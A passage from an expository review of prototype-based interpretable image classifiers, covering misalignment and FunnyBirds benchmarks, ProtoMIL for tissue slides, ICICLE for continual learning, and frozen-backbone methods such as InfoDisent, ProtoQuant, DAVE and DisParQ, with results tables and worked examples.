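Neither colour separation nor user corrections can guarantee that the highlighted box contains the pixels that affected the score. The benchmark by Sacha and colleagues tests this by changing only the pixels outside the box, which should leave the score unchanged if it depends on the box alone.

For each CUB test picture, the benchmark takes the prototype with the highest score and draws a box around the top 10% of values in its similarity map. An algorithm then alters the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, choosing each step to lower the prototype's score. Four measures describe the effect:

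- **Location change** is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, where overlap is the area they share divided by the area they cover together.
- **Activation change** is the percentage by which the prototype's highest similarity score falls.
- **Rank change** is the number of prototypes from other classes that overtake it.
- **Accuracy change** is the drop in the model's accuracy, in percentage points.

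Suppose a head prototype scores 4 and its box measures 60 by 60 pixels. After the alteration, its highest score is 1 and the box is 20 pixels further to the right. The two boxes share 2,400 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the location change is 50%. The activation change is 75%. If seven prototypes of other species now score above 1, the rank change is 7.

Sacha and colleagues also proposed a *compensation training* with two components, an alignment loss and masking. The network processes each training picture twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's activation region blanked out, and the alignment loss penalizes differences between the two similarity maps. Masking covers random rectangles with gray or noise in about half of the training pictures. The table shows results with a ResNet-34 backbone and the best compensation setting for each model.

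| Model | Compensation | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | No | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet | Yes | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | No | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet | Yes | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | No | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
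| ProtoPool | Yes | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | No | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoTree | Yes | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% | 78.0% |

Without compensation, the pixels outside the box could reduce ProtoPNet's top score by almost a quarter on average. TesNet was much more stable, even without its special loss terms, so Sacha and colleagues suspect that the cause is its similarity function, which projects latent patches onto prototypes instead of measuring distance. The backbone also matters, since ProtoPNet's activation changed by only 7.0% with VGG-16, whose latent patches depend on a smaller area of the picture.

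Compensation helped ProtoPNet most and ProtoPool least. At the settings in the table, it did not reduce accuracy on the original pictures, but stronger alignment can reduce it. Masking alone raised ProtoPNet's accuracy to 78.6%, and adding the alignment loss lowered it to 76.5% but improved alignment. The strongest alignment loss cut ProtoTree's accuracy to 72.4%. Computing the loss also makes training about 40% longer.

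The best TesNet on CUB used masking alone, but masking was not enough for ProtoPNet on Stanford Cars. It left the activation change at 28.3%, and only the alignment loss reduced it, to as little as 1.3%.

A large activation change proves that pixels outside the box can affect the score. It doesn't show how much they contributed in the original photograph, because the algorithm searches for changes that lower the score, and these may never occur naturally. A small change is weaker evidence of alignment, since a stronger search might lower the score further.

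### Testing explanations on artificial birds

FunnyBirds lets researchers check an explanation against the effect of removing a body part. Its 50 species combine 26 versions of five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because the birds are computer-generated, researchers can remove the beak from a picture and measure how far the class score falls. They can then compare that drop with the importance the explanation gives to the beak.

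In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) objected that the benchmark represented ProtoPNet's explanations by filled boxes but used more detailed maps for other methods. In one example, a box covered nearly the whole bird and gave the eyes an importance of 333, whereas the similarity map gave them 0. They replaced the boxes with the sum of the similarity maps, each multiplied by its prototype's weight for the class.

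The benchmark's correctness score is

½ + ½ρ

where ρ is the average rank correlation between the importance of the parts in the explanation and the effect of removing them. A score of 1 means that the explanation ranks the parts perfectly, 0.5 means no relation, and 0 means that the ranking is backwards.

Opłatek and colleagues first reported an increase from 0.24 with boxes to 0.73 with similarity maps. They later found an error in the benchmark's code. With the error fixed, boxes scored 0.75 and similarity maps 0.83, which corresponds to a rise in ρ from 0.50 to 0.66. Similarity maps are still better, but most of the original difference came from the error.

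Three of the four completeness measures, which reward an explanation for including all the important parts, fell by 0.04 to 0.07. Opłatek and colleagues argue that boxes did too well on these measures because a large box includes parts that don't matter. The higher correctness score supports their view. However, similarity maps also place each latent patch in its own square of the picture, so using them does not remove spatial misalignment.

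The earlier experiments, which used a separate implementation, also compared backbones. ResNet-50 scored 0.73 for correctness. VGG-19 and DenseNet-169 classified the birds more accurately but scored only 0.48 and 0.49 for correctness, no better than a random ranking. In the misalignment benchmark, however, a VGG backbone did better than a ResNet. The datasets and exact backbones differ, but these results suggest that a model's scores can be local even when its explanations poorly identify which parts matter. FunnyBirds can detect that problem, but only on artificial birds with cleanly separated parts, and removing a whole part does not show whether its colour or its shape mattered.

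### No agreed standard

By 2026 the group was combining several of these tests: Janusz and colleagues evaluated ProtoQuant with FunnyBirds, purity and the misalignment benchmark. The field as a whole has no agreed set, according to the survey by Elhadri and colleagues. In its revised version, they searched 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and selected 53 from 17 leading conferences and journals, 42 of them about images. They then sorted the open problems that the papers mention into four categories:

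- **Prototypes:** models learn too many, or learn ones that people find unclear or irrelevant.
- **Methodology:** models lack theoretical foundations, are difficult to train, and have no standard evaluation.
- **Generalization:** most work covers small differences between similar classes, with one label per image.
- **Safety and use in practice:** models can learn biases and misleading shortcuts, and they lack convenient interfaces for users.

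This method identifies the problems that researchers acknowledge, which may not be the ones that matter most to users. It also misses work that does not cite ProtoPNet or that appeared elsewhere.

Elhadri and colleagues warn that automatic measures of interpretability are simplified substitutes for it. They note that the misalignment benchmark may not support comparisons across several models. Training the same model again can also produce different prototypes, so a good result for one trained network may not hold for the next. Measures such as purity need pictures with labelled parts, which few datasets have.

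Elhadri and colleagues cite the view that the best test is to have experts use explanations in their real work, but researchers rarely do this because of the cost. The user studies of LucidPPN and YoursProtoP recruited participants online and asked them about birds, cars and pets.

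## Scope and stability: medical slides, continual learning and large pretrained networks

Photographs of birds and cars suit prototypes well, since each shows one large object with parts that most people recognize. The Kraków group has also tried prototypes on microscope slides of tissue, in classifiers that keep learning new classes, and with large networks pretrained for general use. Keeping a prototype's meaning stable is a recurring difficulty. A prototype is a point in the backbone's feature space, so if the backbone changes, different image parts may lie close to it.

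### One label for thousands of patches: ProtoMIL

A scanned tissue slide can contain over a billion pixels, too many for a network to process at once. Detailed labelling is slow and expensive, so a slide usually has a single label, such as "tumour" or "normal". *Multiple instance learning* trains on such data by treating each slide as a bag of patches, where the bag has a label but the individual patches don't. In Camelyon16, a dataset of 399 breast cancer slides, the average bag holds 8,871 patches, and fewer than 10% of the patches contain tumour.

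Rymarczyk, Pardyl and colleagues (2021), in *ProtoMIL*, added prototypes to attention pooling, a common technique for such data. ProtoMIL scores every patch against every prototype with ProtoPNet's similarity formula. A small network gives each patch an attention weight, and the weights for a slide add up to 1. To get the slide's score for a prototype, ProtoMIL multiplies each patch's score by its weight and adds the results. If three patches score 5, 1 and 1 for a tumour prototype, their plain average is 2.3. With attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the slide scores 4.2, so a small tumour can still produce a high score when most patches are healthy. Earlier attention methods could show a pathologist which patches mattered most, and ProtoMIL also shows which training patches they resemble.

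Because tumour patches are rare, ordinary training could produce only prototypes of healthy tissue. ProtoMIL therefore multiplies each patch's contribution to the cluster and separation losses by its attention weight, which gives the patches that determine the label more influence over the prototypes.

The table compares ProtoMIL with the strongest competing model on each dataset. Both competing models use attention without prototypes. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

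| Dataset | ProtoMIL accuracy | ProtoMIL AUC | Rival | Rival accuracy | Rival AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisque (58 breast tissue images) | 76.7% | 0.886 | SA-AbMILP | 75.1% | 0.862 |
| Colon Cancer (100 images) | 81.3% | 0.932 | SA-AbMILP | 90.8% | 0.981 |
| Camelyon16 (399 breast cancer slides) | 87.3% | 0.935 | TransMIL | 88.4% | 0.931 |
| TCGA-NSCLC (1,016 lung cancer slides) | 83.7% | 0.918 | TransMIL | 88.4% | 0.960 |
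| TCGA-RCC (884 kidney cancer slides) | 92.8% | 0.961 | TransMIL | 94.7% | 0.988 |

Rymarczyk and colleagues conclude that prototypes do not make the model less effective. That holds for the two breast datasets, but ProtoMIL trails by almost five percentage points on lung slides and by more on colon images, where they attribute the gap to the small dataset. Pruning about 30% of the prototypes made little difference on Camelyon16 but lowered the AUC to 0.880 on both the lung and colon data.

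ProtoMIL has the highest interpretability rating in the paper, but the researchers assigned the ratings themselves, based on what each method can display. They concede that users may still not know which attribute a prototype represents. This matters more for tissue than for birds, because only a specialist can tell whether two patches of cells are alike in a medically relevant way.

### Learning new classes: ICICLE

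For the three large slide datasets, Rymarczyk and colleagues used a backbone already trained on tissue images and left it unchanged. A classifier that learns new classes over time usually has to update its backbone, and then tends to lose the ability to recognize the old ones, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. In *ICICLE*, Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023) describe a related problem for explanations, *interpretability concept drift*. After the network learns new species, a prototype that used to respond to a wing may respond to another part of the same picture. They define the drift as the average absolute difference between the prototype's similarity maps before and after the new training.

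In the ICICLE experiments, the network learns classes in groups, called tasks, and is not allowed to keep any pictures from earlier tasks. Each task has its own prototypes, but all tasks share the backbone. ICICLE adds three remedies to ProtoPNet.

One method is to penalize drift in the old prototypes' similarity scores. The program keeps a copy of the network from before the new task, runs both versions on the new pictures, and raises the penalty when an old prototype's scores differ between them. The penalty applies only where the old prototype matched best, and it worked best when limited to a single cell of the 7 by 7 grid. The other 48 cells can change freely, so the network can still learn the new task. Penalizing changes in the feature vectors was stricter and gave lower accuracy.

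ICICLE also starts new prototypes close to old ones, on the assumption that a new species' wing will resemble wings the network has already been trained on. It collects the new patches that are most similar to existing prototypes, groups them into clusters, and uses the cluster centres as starting points. Prototypes that started far from the old ones often settled on the background.

The last remedy corrects a bias towards recent classes, whose prototypes score higher because the backbone has just adapted to them. After the final task, ICICLE adds a constant to the scores of each earlier task, set so that about 10% of the predictions for the newest pictures switch to that earlier task. This raised accuracy on the first task from 2.8% to 25.5% when the network classified images among all classes.

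The next table shows results on CUB, split into four tasks. Map overlap measures how consistently a prototype's highlighted area stays in the same place, where 1 means no movement. Accuracy is an average over the stages of learning. It is higher when the network is given the task a picture belongs to, because it then has fewer classes to choose from.

| Method | Map overlap | Accuracy, task known | Accuracy, task unknown |
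|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 0.151 | 22.9% | 17.7% |
| EWC, which protects weights important to old tasks | 0.334 | 44.5% | 21.3% |
| Frozen backbone | No movement | 56.0% | 30.9% |
| ICICLE | 0.728 | 65.4% | 35.0% |
| PASS, without prototypes | Not applicable | 77.5% | 39.5% |
| Training on all tasks together | Not applicable | 85.8% | 49.9% |

ICICLE clearly reduces drift, but it is less successful as a classifier. With 20 tasks, its accuracy fell to 9.9% when the task was unknown. Rymarczyk and colleagues accept that people who need a continually learning system may prefer an uninterpretable model with a separate explainer, even though the explanations would be less faithful.

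Freezing the backbone removes drift entirely and did surprisingly well, coming within about four points of ICICLE when the task was unknown. But a backbone trained on other data may lack the features that new classes require. Large pretrained networks reduce this problem, and the group's later models mostly leave them frozen.

### Prototypes from a frozen network: InfoDisent and SIDE

Few prototype models had worked on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of very different objects. *InfoDisent* (Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor, 2024) extended the approach to ImageNet by replacing only the last step of a pretrained classifier.

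A *channel* consists of the numbers at the same position in every latent patch, and it usually responds to a mixture of features. InfoDisent learns a rotation of the vector space that recombines the channels without changing the distances between patches. It then reduces each channel to its largest positive value minus the size of its most negative one, so values of 3, 0.5 and −1 become 2. Only one or two places in the image now affect each channel's result, so training favours channels that respond to something specific.

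Each channel serves as a prototype, and InfoDisent illustrates it with the five training images that activate it most strongly. For a picture of an agaric mushroom, the channels correspond to features such as a cap, a white stem and mossy ground. Class weights cannot be negative, but channel values can, so a feature can still count against a class.

On ImageNet, InfoDisent lowered the accuracy of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 from 81.1% to 79.2%, and MaxVit's only from 83.4% to 83.3%. The explanations were less convincing. When Struski and colleagues asked 60 people per dataset which of two classes the model had chosen, they were right 59.3% of the time on ImageNet and 64.7% on CUB, where guessing would give 50%. In a second study, participants recognized 80.7% of the model's correct predictions on CUB but only 42.7% of its mistakes.

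InfoDisent's explanations are also long. With the SwinV2-S backbone, all 768 prototypes contribute to every ImageNet prediction, and in one example the top four account for only 30% of the class score. *SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski and colleagues, 2025), which Zieliński did not co-author, shortens the explanations by scoring each class independently, removing all but the strongest links between prototypes and classes, and retraining what remains. It used an average of 8.6 prototypes per prediction and reached 82.6% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for InfoDisent and 83.4% for the original network. The drawback is a four-stage training procedure.

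### Prototype drift and ProtoQuant

InfoDisent's prototypes are directions in the vector space and may not closely match any training patch. In ProtoQuant, Janusz and colleagues use *prototype drift* to mean this lack of grounding combined with a second fault, that small changes to a picture can alter which prototypes activate. The second fault occurs in a finished network, whereas the drift in ICICLE comes from a change in the network.

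Their solution is *vector quantization*, which replaces a continuous range of vectors with a limited list, the *codebook*. ProtoQuant starts from a trained classifier and freezes its backbone. It assigns every latent patch of the training images to the most similar codebook entry, then moves that entry towards its assigned patches. If two patches with the values (1.0, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4) are assigned to the same entry, the entry moves towards (0.9, 0.3). This stage uses no class labels. ProtoQuant then fixes the codebook, treats its entries as prototypes, and learns non-negative weights between them and the classes.

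The codebook keeps prototypes close to real data, but less strictly than ProtoPNet's projection does. Each entry tends towards the average of its patches and need not equal any of them.

Leaving the backbone alone nearly halved the time per training pass on CUB, from 22.0 to 11.5 seconds. It also cost little accuracy in most tests:

| Dataset and backbone | Ordinary classifier | ProtoQuant | InfoDisent | PIP-Net |
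|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 77.9% | 67.8% | – |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1% | 82.9% | 82.8% | – |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 80.7% | 80.1% | 79.2% | – |
| CUB, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 87.6% | 84.1% | 84.3% |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 82.5% | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| Stanford Cars, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 92.4% | 92.6% | 90.2% | 88.2% |
| Stanford Cars, ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 88.2% | 92.9% | 86.5% |

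InfoDisent's lead on cars with ResNet-50 probably reflects a better starting point, since Struski and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 had already reached 93.1%.

To test stability, Janusz and colleagues used the group's spatial misalignment benchmark, which alters the pixels outside a prototype's activation region. ProtoViT, in the table below, is a prototype network designed for vision transformers.

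| Model | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 6.8% | 11.7% | 0.34 | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small (transformer) | 0.07% | 20.3% | 0.23 | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| InfoDisent (transformer) | 0.11% | 0.37% | 13.66 | 83.7% | 67.2% |
| ProtoViT (transformer) | 2.92% | 21.7% | 1.28 | 85.4% | 82.8% |

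Among the transformers, ProtoQuant's predictions are the most stable. Its scores stay the same, but the highlighted box moves, which Janusz and colleagues attribute to inaccurate methods for drawing the box. InfoDisent's result shows why stability needs more than one measure. Its top prototype hardly changed in strength or position, but many other prototypes came to score higher, and accuracy fell by 16 points.

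The advantage over older convolutional models is less certain. Janusz and colleagues compare ProtoQuant only with versions of those models that lack the benchmark's compensation training. With that training, TesNet had an activation change of 0.1% and lost 1.1 points of accuracy, both better than ProtoQuant's results with ConvNeXt-Tiny. Their figures for ProtoTree also repeat most of their figures for ProtoPNet and differ from the ProtoTree figures in the original benchmark.

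Stable prototypes can still have mixed meanings. On CUB, ProtoQuant scored 0.47 for body-part purity, about the same as ProtoPNet's 0.46. PIP-Net scored 0.93 with its usual fine grid and retrained backbone, but only 0.34 on the coarser grid that ProtoQuant uses.

Short explanations are also a problem, because accuracy on CUB fell from 87.8% to 67.2% when each class could use only its ten strongest prototypes. Retraining raised it to 86.1%, but retraining also adjusts the codebook, and Janusz and colleagues do not report whether the adjusted entries are as close to the training patches as before.

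### DAVE: a post hoc method for vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and uses *attention* to combine information from all of them. A common way to explain its predictions is to calculate the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For transformers, the resulting gradient maps are often noisy and show a grid along the patch edges. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that removes much of this noise.

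They write each layer of the network as

F(X) = L(X)X + B

where X is the layer's input, B is a constant and L(X) is a linear transformation that itself depends on the input. By the product rule, the gradient has two parts. The first is L(X), the transformation that the layer applied to this image. The second describes how L would change if the image were slightly different, and it can amplify tiny fluctuations. DAVE discards the second part. In a one-number example with L(x) = x and B = 0, an input of 3 gives an output of 9. The gradient is 6, half from each part. Multiplying the input by the gradient gives 18, while multiplying it by L(3) = 3 gives the true output of 9.

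The grid remains at this point because it is part of L(X). DAVE therefore rotates the image by up to 20 degrees, adds a little noise, calculates the map, and rotates the map back. It repeats this to get 50 maps and averages them. The outline of a bird lands in the same place each time, but the grid does not turn with the image, so rotating the map back leaves the grid at a different angle in each map, and averaging blurs it away.

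Wróbel and colleagues tested whether the maps highlight the right object in ImageNet pictures. On one localization score, DAVE beat the best of six other methods on all four standard transformers, by 1.3 to 11.9 percentage points. On a second score, the share of the map's total that falls inside the object's bounding box, DAVE was best on three transformers and trailed by 2.2 points on ViT-B/16. Both scores favor maps that stay on the object, but a faithful map should highlight the background if the model relies on it. Deleting pixels is a better test of faithfulness. When the researchers removed the pixels that each method ranked as least important, the class probability stayed highest with DAVE's ranking.

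DAVE also outperformed the built-in explanations of B-cos networks, which are interpretable by design, reaching 78.6% on the bounding-box score compared with 69.4%. This counts somewhat against the group's premise that built-in explanations are better, although the score measures only how well a map picks out the object.

Zieliński, the fifth of DAVE's six authors, told Nauka w Polsce that the method is meant to show which parts of an image mattered most for a particular decision. Rymarczyk added that experts in high-risk fields could use it to check whether a model relies on relevant features or accidental artefacts. He said the team was extending it to text and to models that combine text with images. Wróbel said that DAVE uses knowledge of the transformer's internal structure, unlike methods that treat the model as a black box. The International Conference on Machine Learning selected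 the paper as a spotlight, a distinction given to about 2.2% of submissions in 2026.

None of them presented DAVE as a replacement for prototypes. DAVE shows where the evidence is, but not which training examples it resembles or whether other classes share it. The ProtoQuant preprint, also dated 9 February 2026, shares three authors with DAVE, yet in it Janusz and colleagues write that post hoc methods often give "fragile or misleading approximations of model behavior". The group has not withdrawn its criticism of post hoc methods, but it no longer relies on prototypes alone. Dubovik and colleagues had already combined InfoDisent and SIDE with an older post hoc method, Integrated Gradients.

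### Whether a frozen backbone limits the prototypes

*ProtoQuant* and *InfoDisent* both depend on features from a pretrained backbone. *OPAL* (2026), which proposes a prototype network trained in a single stage, argues that such methods cannot reshape the features they explain, so their prototypes can be no better than those features. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), a study of a network for gastrointestinal images, argues for freezing the backbone because if it adapts to the prototypes, an analysis of the prototypes no longer describes the original network. The choice to freeze the backbone therefore depends on whether the goal is to build an interpretable classifier or to understand an existing one.

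The group's own evidence suggests that a frozen backbone allows more than ProtoQuant achieved. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), including Zieliński and Rymarczyk, learned part concepts from a frozen DINOv2, a large network trained on images without labels. DisParQ has a list of 1,024 concepts, selects at most 16 for each image, and assigns every location to exactly one of them. A separate code records how the concept looks in that image, such as the type of a wheel, so the list does not need an entry for each variant. DisParQ is trained without class labels to reconstruct DINOv2's overall description of the image from the concepts and codes alone.

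A simple classifier trained on the reconstruction reached 83.2% on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2 itself. On CUB, DisParQ's purity was 54.5%, compared with 24.6% for ProtoQuant's codebook on the same backbone. Part of that gap may come from DisParQ's finer grid, since the grid strongly affected PIP-Net's purity.

Pardyl and colleagues also compared DisParQ with CFM, a 2026 method by Wittenmayer and colleagues that locates concepts in an image and names them in words. DisParQ's concepts matched the same part more consistently across images, scoring 16.3 against 12.4, while CFM's were slightly less likely to mix several parts. The comparison is not entirely even, because CFM used a different backbone trained on images with text. CFM's names are also an advantage that these scores do not measure, since DisParQ's users have to work out what a concept means from example patches.

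In one study, 120 participants saw a concept and had to pick the matching region from four in a new picture. They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 53% with CFM, compared with 25% for guessing. This tests whether people understand what a concept refers to more directly than a purity score does. Even with DisParQ, though, participants picked the wrong region almost a third of the time.
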